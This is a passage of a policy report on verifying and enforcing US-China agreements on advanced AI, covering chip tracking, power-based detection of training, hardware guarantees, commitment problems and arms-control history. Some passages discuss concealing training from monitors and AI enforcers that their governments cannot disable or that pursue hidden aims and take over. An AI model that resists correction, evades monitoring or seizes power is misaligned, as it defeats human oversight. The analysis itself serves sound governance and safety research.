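| Physical steps | Very for rocket launches, much less for weapons work | Rockets are bright and loud, but a weapons laboratory can look like any other |
| AI development | Partly | Large data centres stand out, but the work inside them doesn't |
| Use of AI | Hardly | The same model on the same chips can plan a lesson or an attack |

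A promise to share a fraction of a resource is harder to check than a promise to share a fixed amount. Suppose the US promised China a fifth of its computing power and delivered two million chips. China would need to know whether the US had ten million chips or twenty million, so it would have to check American AI development as well as the delivery.

AI could also make weapons work harder to detect. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models a race between technology that helps countries build nuclear weapons and technology that helps others detect them. In its most extreme scenario, the chance of undetected proliferation within ten years is 76%, or about 59% with a very large investment in detection. The exact figures depend on guesses about future technology, but they suggest governments should develop better detectors before they need them.

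Promises about how countries use AI are the hardest to check. In November 2026, the US government announced that Presidents Trump and Xi both believed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). A software update could also undo whatever an inspector had confirmed.

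Most research on verification is about AI development, where inspectors at least have something physical to look for.

### Finding the chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two tasks for inspectors: checking that declared computing work is what its owner says it is, and checking that nobody is doing large amounts of undeclared work. Both require knowing where the chips are.

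New chips are the easiest to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced ones, three companies make the memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Inspectors at a few factories could register each chip and track it to a data centre.

Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the others, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run around 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. These data centres are identifiable mainly by their cooling equipment. Smaller ones look much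 like hospitals or offices from above.

A chip could also help prove its location. A server sends it a coded message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that several dozen servers around the world could do this for less than $1 million over several years.

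Inspectors could also use electricity data to look for hidden computing. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) considers groups of 16 H100s, the largest that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored. Each group would use about as much electricity as 20 American homes. A secret project would need around 130 of these groups to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in two years, and about 235,000 places in the US could hold one. If inspectors visited fewer than 3,000 of those places a year, chosen at random, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one group within the two years. The US workplace safety regulator already carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

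A training run a tenth as large would need only about 13 groups, and finding one would take around 24,000 inspections a year. Parshall also assumes that inspectors trust the electricity data, can enter any building and never miss any chips. An American inspector in China, or a Chinese inspector in the US, would probably have much less freedom.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to know whether anyone is using them for forbidden training. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a method called compute accounting, which could work as follows:

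1. The operator logs what each chip does and saves copies of a model at intervals during its training.
2. The operator gives inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of each record. This short code reveals almost nothing about the record, but it will no longer match if anyone changes the record later.
3. Inspectors pick some records at random. A data centre that both sides trust repeats that part of the work, to see whether it gets the same result.
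4. Inspectors add up the time that the confirmed work took and compare it with the total time the chips were available.

The last step has to be very precise. A data centre with 10,000 H100s provides 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors can account for 7 million of them, the remaining 200,000 are enough for about 3 × 10²³ operations if the chips run at 40% of their top speed. This is below the level that MIRI's draft bans, but 30 times the level at which developers need approval. Inspectors would have to account for about 99.9% of the chip-hours to rule out any unapproved training run.

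Sensors could make the records harder to fake. When thousands of chips train a model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a meter outside the operator's control could detect this rhythm. In simulated data, the meter detected at least 96% of training runs within five minutes when the operator wasn't hiding anything. Over a full day, it detected at least 87% of runs that used the best concealment the researchers could find. However, other computing work with a similar rhythm can cause false alarms.

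Inspectors could also record the data that passes between chips, but each side would worry that the other had tampered with the recorder. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to fingerprint all the data entering and leaving a group of chips without relying on a processor that both sides trust. Like compute accounting, this can only show what chips are doing if inspectors know about them.

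### Relying on people

A secret AI project needs staff, and some of them might report it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests large rewards for whistleblowers, and asylum for them and their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010.

Larger projects are much harder to keep secret. Suppose 200 people know about a project, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them reports it within a year is 87%. With 20 people, it is 18%. As AI does more of the research, a secret project will need fewer people, so whistleblowing may become less effective just as an intelligence explosion begins.

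Governments could also station auditors inside AI companies. The US has kept full-time inspectors at its nuclear power plants since 1978. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that auditors could fairly easily spot forbidden work, because most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and log their experiments. This may be true in companies the auditors know about, but the auditors would also see valuable trade secrets.

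Interviews with researchers would reveal less about a company's technology. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff at the sites they visit. It also lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, but no country has used this right.

Intelligence agencies would use spies, intercepted messages and records of chip purchases to look for undeclared projects. They don't need the other country's permission, but a government may be unwilling to share its evidence with other members if that would expose its sources.

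### What is ready now?

The ratings below draw on Ansari's review of hardware methods and on Baker and colleagues' assessment of methods that rely on people.

| Method | State of development |
|---|---|
| Inspections of known data centres | Ready |
| Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence | Ready, but nobody knows how well they would work |
| Power meters | Ready for finding heavy users, but less so for recognising AI training |
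| Chip registers and location checks | Need engineering, but no scientific breakthrough |
| Devices that record data passing between chips | Still research |
| Training records that inspectors can check without seeing secrets | Still research |
| Meters and limits built into chips | Still research |

Ansari observes that the methods a treaty most needs are also the least developed. He cites an estimate that chip companies would take 18 months to four years to develop built-in meters, which would then take another four years to become widespread. If companies started now, the meters might not be common until some time between 2032 and 2034.

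An agreement made before better verification technology is available would have to rely mainly on inspectors. Scher and Thiergart are fairly optimistic about this, because inspectors with enough access can often substitute for that technology. For example, an inspector can count chips in person if the chips can't report their own location. But governments would have to let foreigners into some of their most sensitive buildings.

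Governments could start preparing before they agree on any limits. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the American think tank IFP. IFP recommends that the US use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Chinese and Western researchers have also begun to study verification together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper, argues that verification could widen the range of risks on which the two countries can cooperate.

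### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

An ideal inspector would see everything, report only whether the rules had been kept, and have no loyalty to either side. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a device to do this job. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed case with a second chip, called a guarantee processor, that monitored all the data going in and out. If anyone tampered with the case, the device would erase the secret key it used to sign its reports, and it could also permanently disable the AI chip.

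The guarantee processor could confirm roughly where the chip was, how much computation had gone into a model, or how the model had scored on a safety test. It could report that training had used fewer than 10²⁴ operations without giving the exact number. Such limited reporting would be a major advantage over ordinary inspections, which might reveal how close the race is.

The device could also enforce limits. For example, it could refuse to take part in a large training run unless several governments had approved the run. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that the processor would need a reliable clock to enforce rules that depend on time, such as a licence that expires.

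These devices might also let a country give a rival a lasting copy of its AI model with the safeguards intact. Petrie and colleagues suggest putting the model on protected chips that the recipient controls. The recipient could then use the model privately but couldn't alter it or pass it on.

The recipient would still need protection from later changes to the rules. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips might have to install an update every three months or so to keep working. A country that controlled the updates could use them to stop its rival from using the chips, so the recipient would want a veto over updates or a set of uses that no update could block.

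Both sides would also have to trust the design. Some people suspect that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, so China would have reason to worry about hidden flaws in an American device. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that countries could design the device together and justify every choice to one another. Alternatively, each side could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two gave different results. But both sides would still have to trust the device's case and the mechanism that compared the two processors.

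Even if the design is good, a factory could secretly build something else, so Aarne and Petrie want representatives of each side at the factories and independent tests of every guarantee processor. Inspectors would also take about one finished device in every thousand and examine it in great detail. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, this sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. The chance would be over 99% for 5,000 devices, but only 0.1% for a single device. Sampling would therefore help prevent large secret training runs, which need many chips, but would do little to prevent the theft of a model, which might need only one.

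Nobody has yet built a version of these devices that could withstand a determined government. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early ones to be less secure and to support only simpler rules. Countries would also have to monitor or replace the millions of existing AI chips that lack the devices.

### Progress that needs few chips

Checks on chips may miss improvements in software. Scher cites a study of the technical advances behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those advances with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

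A secret project would still need larger experiments, because many ideas that look good in small tests disappoint at full size. But better software would make its data centre harder to spot. If the computation needed for training keeps falling by two thirds a year, a training run that takes 100,000 H100s today will take fewer than 10,000 in a little over two years, and satellites can't reliably find a data centre that small.

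The American defence think tank NIPP (2026) objects to treating AI as a weapon that countries can count and limit. It sees AI as a general-purpose technology, and competition over it as a contest between industries. This is a good argument against a treaty that only counts chips, because the number of chips becomes a less reliable measure of a country's AI each year. It is weaker against a treaty that also monitors research and lowers its limits as software improves.

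### Detection time and breakout time

Even a reliable inspection system could find a breach too late. The other parties must discover the breach and respond within the breakout time, which is how long the cheating country needs to gain a decisive lead.

Suppose a secret project would need 24 months to gain that lead at today's rate of progress, and other governments would need three months to respond. Suppose also that inspectors would take six months on average to discover the project, with the same chance of finding it in each month that it remains hidden.

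| Speed of AI progress | Breakout time | Latest useful discovery | Chance of discovery in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 24 months | 21 months | 97% |
| Twice as fast | 12 months | 9 months | 78% |
| Four times as fast | 6 months | 3 months | 39% |
| Ten times as fast | 2.4 months | Already too late | 0% |

If progress were four times as fast as today, the time available to discover the project would fall to a seventh of what it is now, because governments would still take three months to respond. Inspectors would have to find the project in under four weeks on average to keep a 97% chance of discovering it in time. At ten times today's speed, even immediate discovery would be too late unless governments also responded faster.

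The time available to detect cheating can shrink even while everyone obeys the agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which two countries stop improving their AI but keep adding computing power. If the trailing country cheats at the start, it needs 12 months to catch up with the leader. After a year it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7 months, because it would have more chips to cheat with. Inspectors who took ten months to discover a breach would be fast enough at first but too slow a year later.

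In Gan's illustrative scenario, a country that cheats from the start of a three-year pause overtakes the leader, but the leader still reaches the most advanced AI first once it restarts development. Cheating is therefore decisive only if the country can use its temporary lead, for example to win a war.

Restricting research could give inspectors more time, as Parshall's inspection targets show. A long secret training run eventually stops being worthwhile, because a project that starts later with better chips and software can overtake it. At recent rates of progress and investment, that point comes after about four and a half months. Under a treaty like MIRI's, which slows improvements in both chips and software, it would come after about two years. A treaty that stopped large training runs but didn't slow research or chip production would need much faster inspections.

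## What would hold the strongest party to its promise?

Catching a country that breaks an agreement is useful only if the others can then make it stop. While the parties are about equally strong, each can usually hurt the others or withhold something they need. Once one of them is dominant, it can ignore protests and sanctions. Its rivals know this, so they have reason to doubt the promise from the day it is made.

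### The commitment problem

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational governments ever fight. War is costly, so there should always be a settlement that both sides would prefer. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which such a settlement exists but the two sides can't rely on it because one of them would later gain by breaking it.

His simplest example is two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. They could agree to leave each other alone if there were a sheriff in town. Otherwise, neither can trust the other, however long they expect to be neighbours, because a dead man can't retaliate.

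A shift in power can cause the same problem between governments that understand each other perfectly. Before the First World War, German leaders feared Russia's growing military strength. Russia might have liked to promise that it would never push hard enough in the Balkans to endanger Austria-Hungary. But a stronger Russia would have had a strong incentive to do so, and Austria would have had to give way. Fearon thinks such a promise was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. In his account, a declining country may attack even if it doesn't expect an invasion, because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later.

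Powell (2006) showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* that bargaining breaks down when one side's gain in power from one period to the next exceeds what the two sides would together gain by not fighting.

An example with made-up numbers shows why. Suppose the US and China would have an even chance of winning a war today, and the war would destroy a fifth of everything at stake. By fighting now, China can expect half of the remaining 80%, or 40%. Suppose also that, from next year on, AI will make the US certain to win any war. The US could then get 80% by fighting, so it would accept no less in negotiations, and China could keep at most 20%. If China cares mainly about the long run, it does better by fighting now.

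Both countries would prefer an even split to this war. The US could offer one today and still demand 80% next year. With these odds, China would hold back only if a war destroyed at least a third of everything. A nuclear war would destroy far more than that, which is a strong reason for caution. But a government might start with sabotage or a limited strike and hope the fighting didn't spread.

The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and concludes that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war. Other researchers think such a war is unlikely. Fearon doubts that Germany's fear of Russia's rise was enough to cause the war in 1914, though it made Germany more willing to risk war.

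He also describes a partial solution, in which a rising country hands over some of the sources of its new strength so that its rival has less to fear. European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains for this reason. A country pulling ahead in AI could similarly share chips or models, provided it did so before its lead became decisive.

### When retaliation is enough

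Countries often keep agreements because they want the other side to keep cooperating. A simple repeated game shows when this works. Suppose an agreement is worth 1 a year to each country while both keep it. A country that breaks it gets d once and then nothing, because the other stops cooperating. Let w be the weight a government puts on each year compared with the year before. If w is 0.9, a gain next year counts for 90% as much as the same gain now.

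Keeping the agreement forever is worth

1 + w + w² + … = 1 / (1 − w),

so a government will keep it if this is at least d, which means that

w ≥ 1 − 1/d.

If a breach yields 5, w must be at least 0.8. If it yields 100, w must be at least 0.99. w depends on both the government's patience and the chance that the arrangement will last. If there is a 10% chance each year that an election or a new technology will end the arrangement, even a perfectly patient government has a w of 0.9, and it will cheat if a breach yields more than 10.

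The result changes if a breach brings permanent dominance. Suppose dominance is worth g every year, where g is greater than 1. Breaking the agreement is then worth g / (1 − w), which is more than the 1 / (1 − w) from keeping it, whatever w is. No amount of patience is enough to make a government keep the agreement, and the more patient it is, the more it gains from cheating.

The threat of retaliation can keep parties to an agreement only while none of them could win outright with a single breach. Some proposals try to prevent any country from gaining that ability, while others try to ensure that the winner doesn't get to decide whether to keep the promise.

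### Growing in step

Forethought's 2026 analysis suggests that rivals could agree to grow in proportion, so that neither gets far enough ahead to dominate. If one side grew too fast, the other would retaliate while it still could. This would work only if each side could see the other's strength, no single breach could be decisive, and both cared enough about future cooperation.

The US and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear arsenals and watched each other by satellite. They also limited missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, because a country that could block retaliation might be tempted to attack. Rivals in AI might likewise have to leave their data centres open to attack.

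AI would be much harder to keep in balance. If two countries started out equally strong and one secretly grew 10% more than the other each year, it would be about 2.6 times as strong after ten years. If an intelligence explosion compressed those ten years of growth into one, inspectors would have to notice the difference within months. In their 2025 work on hardware guarantees, Aarne and Petrie consider capping the computation used for training. But a country with more chips could use them to run AI systems that research better algorithms, and so pull ahead under the same cap.

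The leader would also have to give up most of its advantage. Aarne and Petrie expect it to prefer a narrower promise that would let it keep growing, such as not undermining its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Its rivals should be wary of this, because they might have no bargaining power left by the time someone invented a weapon that the promise didn't cover.

### Threatening to disable each other's AI

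Countries could also deter a breach by threatening sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) introduced the idea of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named after the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear strategy. If any state made an aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, separates two claims that people often confuse. One is that deterrent threats will stop the US from building superintelligence alone. The other is that people should encourage these threats so that the US and China advance slowly and safely together. The first claim might correctly predict how governments will behave, but promoting the threats could still be dangerous.

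Sabotage works only if the rival notices the project in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than the proposal assumes. A government could act too late if it waited for proof, or attack a harmless project if it acted on suspicion. If the chance of such a mistake were 2% each year, the chance of at least one in 20 years would be about 33%. Any attack could also lead to a wider war.

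Aarne and Petrie describe a gentler version, in which AI chips would need regular digital licences from both countries. Either country could then switch off much of the other's computing without bombing anything. A country that was falling behind could use this power to demand that the leader slow down or share its technology. But it could also use the power for blackmail in an unrelated dispute, and it couldn't switch off secret chips that didn't need a licence.

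### Giving AI the job of enforcement

A government could instead try to make its own promise impossible to break. Forethought's analysis suggests giving AI systems the authority to retaliate against a breach, even if the government no longer wanted to retaliate. It compares this to "Dead Hand", the Soviet system for nuclear retaliation, except that AI could scale its response to the breach. A government could also let an AI damage the government's own assets if the government broke its word.

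An AI could hold a government to the treaty only if it understood the terms and carried them out, the government could not replace or disable it, and the rival could confirm both. These requirements conflict with ordinary AI safety practice. Developers want to be able to correct an AI that has the wrong goals, but a government that could correct the AI could also tell it to ignore the treaty.

Alternatively, the US and China could build an enforcer together. Forethought imagines an impartial, AI-run military strong enough to deter either country from cheating. A world police force has never been feasible, partly because everyone would try to take control of it. Forethought hopes that an AI designed by both sides would be hard to corrupt and easy to check.

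The enforcer would have to stay strong enough to stop both countries as they grew more powerful, so it would need some of the best AI and weapons in the world. If the AI had hidden aims, the two governments would have given it powerful weapons with which to pursue them.

A less drastic option is for countries to become so dependent on each other that breaking away would seriously harm any of them. Members of the European Union merged their trade policy and competition rules, and many adopted a common currency, partly to make war between them harder to imagine. But this protects a weaker country only while the stronger one needs what the weaker one supplies.

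### Building AI together

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, propose that the two countries develop AI together. They think an agreement to give up AI would sacrifice too much, because the same models that strengthen armies could also cure diseases and create wealth. AI is easier to share than missiles, since copying a model costs almost nothing. But a country that merely promised to share its best model could hand over an inferior one and keep the better one secret.

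One proposal is a joint lab that stays ahead of every other lab. It would merge leading American and Chinese companies, perhaps OpenAI and DeepSeek, and hire the best researchers from both countries. Both governments would direct their AI investment to it, so that it had the most computing power in the world. The lab would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The countries would also split the computing power for running these models about equally, because a country that could run only one copy for every 10,000 of its rival's would gain little from having the same model.

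The joint lab would remove much of the reason to race, because neither country could expect to get better AI by working alone. It would also give researchers more time to work on safety. But a secret national project could begin with everything its researchers had learned at the lab, so the lab would have to stay ahead of any project a government could hide. The agreement to split computing power would also need enforcing, since each government could seize the chips on its own territory. Putting half the chips in each country would at least stop either from taking them all.

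Washington would be hard to persuade to support the lab because the US would have to give up its current lead. Goldstein and Salib describe the only loss from cooperation as "giving up a shot at ruling the world". Some leaders may consider that a very great loss, and others may think they could get most of the benefits of AI without China's help.

### What the US could do alone

The US can reassure its rivals without waiting for a treaty. *Demonstrating Restraint*, the February 2026 paper on foreign governments' fear of "trampling", examines how the US could convince them that it would not use AI to threaten their survival, even if it gained the power to do so. The paper argues that this is in the US's own interest, because a frightened rival might start a war. During the Cold War, the US sometimes designed its nuclear forces to make war less likely rather than to win one.

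Such a promise is hard to believe, partly because a penalty that looks severe today might mean little to a country that AI had made vastly richer. American intentions could also change, either because a new president takes office or because the prospect of so much power changes the current one.

The paper compares four kinds of signal, which differ in when the US would pay for them.

| When the US pays | Example | Would it reassure a rival? |
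|---|---|---|
| Only if it breaks its promise | Damage to its reputation after a public pledge | A little, but a dominant country may not care about its reputation |
| Now, whatever it does later | Money spent today to show goodwill | Hardly, because an aggressive US would pay too |
| Later, whatever it does | The upkeep of a costly programme | Hardly, for the same reason |
| Now, with a refund if it keeps its promise | Assets left with a third party | Yes, if the US would lose more than it gained by cheating |

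Spending money to show goodwill works badly because an aggressive government has even more reason to do it than a peaceful one. Both want to avoid a preventive attack, but the aggressive government also wants time to become dominant. Only a penalty for breaking the promise changes what the aggressive government would do afterwards, and the penalty must be at least as large as the gains from domination.

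A rival needs only partial reassurance. In the paper's model, it refrains from preventive war if the chance of being trampled is no greater than the harm it would suffer from the war divided by the harm it would suffer from being trampled. If being trampled would be ten times as bad as the war, a rival would tolerate a 10% chance of it.

For example, suppose China would attack if it saw more than a 10% chance of being trampled by the US. It thinks there is a 50% chance that AI could give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, a 50% chance that the US would be the one to get it, and a 60% chance that the US would then trample China. The overall chance is 15%, so China would attack. If American reassurance lowered the 60% to 35%, the overall chance would fall below 9% and China would hold back. But if China were sure that the US was about to become dominant, reassurance would have to lower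 the 60% to 10%. Reassurance is therefore much more promising, according to the paper, when a rival is unsure what AI can do than when it is certain.

The US could begin several of the proposed measures now.

| Measure | When it could start | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks about American aims | Now | Talk is cheap, so rivals learn little from it |
| Putting respect for sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave | Now | Models don't always follow these documents, and the US could rewrite them |
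| Strict rules and audits for the government's own use of AI | Now | They make AI slower to use, and a later government could relax them |
| Appointing officials with a record of restraint | Now | Officials leave, and power might change them |
| More oversight of secret weapons programmes | Now, though some changes need a law | It could reveal that new weapons are coming |
| A larger role for Congress in decisions to attack | After Congress passes a law | Presidents would lose some freedom to act quickly |
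| Chips that prevent AI from gaining certain dangerous abilities | Probably after several years of research | AI could still help to invent weapons in other ways |

The oversight proposals are the most specific. The Pentagon protects its most sensitive projects through Special Access Programs, and the defence secretary can limit information about some of them to a handful of people in Congress. The paper suggests removing that power for weapons developed with AI. The Pentagon could also state that it would use these weapons only in response to aggression.

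Congress could require presidents to consult it before a first strike, meaning an attack designed to prevent retaliation. Presidents have often used force without its prior approval, as in Libya in 2011 and Iran in 2025. A new law would need to be worded to cover attacks with AI weapons, which might involve no soldiers and end in an hour. A bill from 2014, which never passed, covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. Congress would also need to close gaps in the law on covert action, which sometimes lets a president delay telling the congressional intelligence committees about an operation.

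None of these measures would physically stop a determined president, and some could backfire. New rules for AI weapons might convince China that the US was close to having such weapons. If the US became good at making binding promises, other countries might also press it to make unreasonable ones. The paper offers these measures in the hope that several weak ones together would reassure a rival more than any one alone.

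### Deposits, locks and automatic penalties

*Demonstrating Restraint* also describes stronger measures that would need new technology or radical political change. One is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable that the US would lose if it broke its promise. A deposit of money would work only until the US got it back. The US could instead keep many of its AI chips indefinitely in a country it didn't control and use them over the internet. The host could destroy them if the US attacked anyone.

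The deposit would have to be worth more to the US than domination, and no Congress is likely to approve a deposit that large. It would also have to grow with the American economy to remain a deterrent. An aggressive US might try to seize the chips as it attacked, but hitting two targets at once would make the attack harder.

The US could also build weapons that couldn't strike first. A missile that shut down when it crossed a certain border would only have to track its own location. A weapon that fired only in response to an attack would have to detect the attack, and either side might try to fool it. Rivals would need proof that these weapons made up most of the American arsenal and that the US wasn't secretly building ordinary ones.

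A third possibility is an automatic penalty. For example, sensors might cut the power to important military data centres if they detected an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a slower version of this. If a participant reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. An automatic penalty for the US would be more dangerous, because a rival could disable American defences by faking evidence of a violation. According to the paper, the US would be very unlikely to accept any of these stronger measures today.

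### When cheating is too dangerous

Even a country that could get away with cheating might decide that restarting the race was too risky. Aarne and Petrie model this choice. They give continued cooperation a value of 1, and give both defeat and catastrophe a value of 0. U is the value of winning, D is the chance that an unrestricted race ends in catastrophe, and P is the chance that the first country to cheat would win if there were no catastrophe. A country keeps the agreement if

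U × (1 − D) × P < 1.

They suggest that winning might be worth 1.5 and that the chance of catastrophe might be 10%. Cheating is then worthwhile only if P is above about 74%. If inspectors found the breach quickly, the other country could rejoin the race almost immediately, and P might stay close to 50%.

| Value of winning (U) | Chance of catastrophe (D) | Cheating pays if the chance of winning (P) is above |
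|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 5 | 10% | 22% |

Whether the strongest party keeps its promise depends most on how much more it values winning than an even split. With the payoffs in Moorhouse's model and logarithmic utility, winning is worth only about 1.08 times as much as an even split, so a 10% chance of catastrophe would deter even a country that was otherwise certain to win. If the country instead valued resources in direct proportion to their quantity, winning would be worth twice as much as an even split. At the same risk of catastrophe, it would then gain from cheating if it had a 56% chance of winning if catastrophe were avoided. The dislike of risk that makes a sharing agreement attractive therefore also makes it easier to keep.

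If the danger is high enough, cheating is never worthwhile. Aarne and Petrie's inequality implies that this happens when the chance of catastrophe, D, is above 1 − 1/U, where U is the value of winning, though they give the threshold as 1/U. The difference is large for ambitious countries. If winning is worth 5, the chance of catastrophe must be above 80%, not 20%, to deter a country that is sure it would otherwise win.

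The model also treats defeat as being as bad as catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie acknowledge is unrealistic. If defeat had a value of 0.3, the limit in their main example would fall from 74% to about 68%.

A more serious problem is that the risk of catastrophe may shrink as the leader pulls ahead. A country with a large lead can slow down and take more precautions, as Aarne and Petrie also note. The risk may therefore deter cheating while the race is close, but it can't deter a country that has already won safely. At that point D is 0 and P is 1, so any country that values dominance more than cooperation will break its promise.

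Their model also gives a reason to be careful with automatic enforcement. Suppose every AI chip blocks forbidden work, and one country secretly finds a way around the restriction. The cheat may then gain a large lead, because its rival's chips are still locked. If the agreement relies on inspections instead, the rival can respond as soon as it discovers the breach. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect inspections to make an agreement more stable in most cases. But if the agreement collapsed, both countries would have unrestricted chips ready for a very fast race.

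### If nobody can make AI trustworthy

The most powerful remedies depend on solving alignment. An AI that enforces a treaty could punish an innocent country if it misunderstood its instructions, or use its weapons to take over if it had its own aims. Writing sovereignty into a model's instructions achieves little if the model doesn't follow them. A joint lab could still reduce the pressure to race, but its members might end up sharing an AI that none of them could control.

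However, solving alignment could make some agreements harder to keep, because a government that trusted its AI would have less reason to fear the catastrophe that might otherwise deter it from racing. In Aarne and Petrie's main example, removing the 10% chance of catastrophe lowers the limit from 74% to 67%.

Without trustworthy AI, countries could still use simpler means: keeping their nuclear deterrents, placing chips on each other's territory, withholding essential supplies and using locks that don't depend on an AI's judgement. They could enforce limits on AI development, or a delay in claiming space resources, this way as long as each side could still hurt the other. Recipients could also keep any benefits they already held and could defend. But if one country became dominant anyway, the others would have no way to collect what it still owed them.

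## Have powerful actors kept promises like these?

No country has ever had the kind of dominance that superintelligence might bring, so history can't show directly whether such a country would keep its word. But powerful countries have often promised to give up weapons or profitable industries. Unlike Intelsat and the Antarctic Treaty, which concerned things that were not yet worth much, the agreements below concerned things that governments or companies already valued.

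| Agreement | What the parties would give up | How others could check | Who gained | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Large warships above agreed limits | Published figures and spying | All five members saved money | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the limits ended in 1936 |
| Baruch Plan (1946) | American atomic bombs and every country's independent nuclear projects | International inspectors | Nobody | Never adopted |
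| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Nuclear weapons, for all but five members | International inspectors, mainly in countries without the bomb | The five kept their weapons, and the others faced fewer nuclear-armed neighbours | In force, but nine countries have nuclear weapons |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | All biological weapons | No inspectors | Honest members saved money, but the Soviet Union built a secret arsenal | In force, still without inspectors |
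| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (1972) | Nationwide missile defences | Satellites | Both sides could still deter an attack | The US left in 2002 |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | Trade reports and measurements of the air | Almost everyone | In force, with about 99% of the chemicals eliminated |
| START treaties (1991 and 2010) | Long-range nuclear weapons above agreed limits | Satellites, shared data and inspections | Both sides saved money and faced fewer warheads | The last one expired on 5 February 2026 |

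### Who goes first?

The Baruch Plan is the closest of these to an advance agreement about AI, because it combined a promise to share with a promise to refrain. In 1946 only the US had atomic bombs. Its representative at the United Nations, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would control all dangerous nuclear work and spread the peaceful benefits. The US would give up its bombs only after the authority's controls were working. No country would be able to veto punishment for breaking the rules.

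The Soviet Union wanted the US to destroy its bombs before inspections began, and refused to give up its veto. If the Soviet Union had let inspectors in first, it would have revealed its nuclear sites to a country that still had bombs and might decide not to disarm. If the US had disarmed first, the Soviet Union could have kept working on a bomb in secret. The Soviet Union was also only three years from testing its own bomb, so it had little reason to accept second place permanently. By 1946 the US had already won the race to build the first bomb, so the two sides were no longer behind a veil of ignorance about who would be ahead.

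### When the strongest country signs

A country that is pulling ahead sometimes agrees to stop. After the First World War, the US was building a fleet that Britain and Japan would have struggled to match. At the Washington conference in 1921, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes offered to scrap 30 large American warships, half of them still under construction. The US and Britain settled on fleets of 525,000 tons each, and Japan accepted 315,000.

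American leaders gave up their lead partly because Congress didn't want to pay for it. They also bargained hard, because American codebreakers had read Tokyo's instructions and knew that Japan would settle for 60% of the American total. The members then competed to build smaller ships that the treaty didn't limit. Many Japanese officers resented the lower share, and once they gained more influence over their government, Japan left the treaty.

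The ABM Treaty lasted longer, even though the Soviet Union violated it. American satellites spotted a forbidden radar in Siberia in 1983, and Soviet officials admitted the breach six years later. The treaty survived because one radar changed little. In December 2001, ten years after the Soviet Union collapsed, President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal because the US no longer wanted the treaty. Russia objected but could do little about it.

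The US broke no promise when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, because the treaty allowed either side to withdraw on six months' notice. But Russia lost the treaty's protection at a time when Russia was much weaker than the Soviet Union had been at the signing in 1972. If the winner of an AI race could leave a sharing agreement on the same terms, the agreement would be worth almost nothing to the loser.

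### The secret Soviet weapons programme

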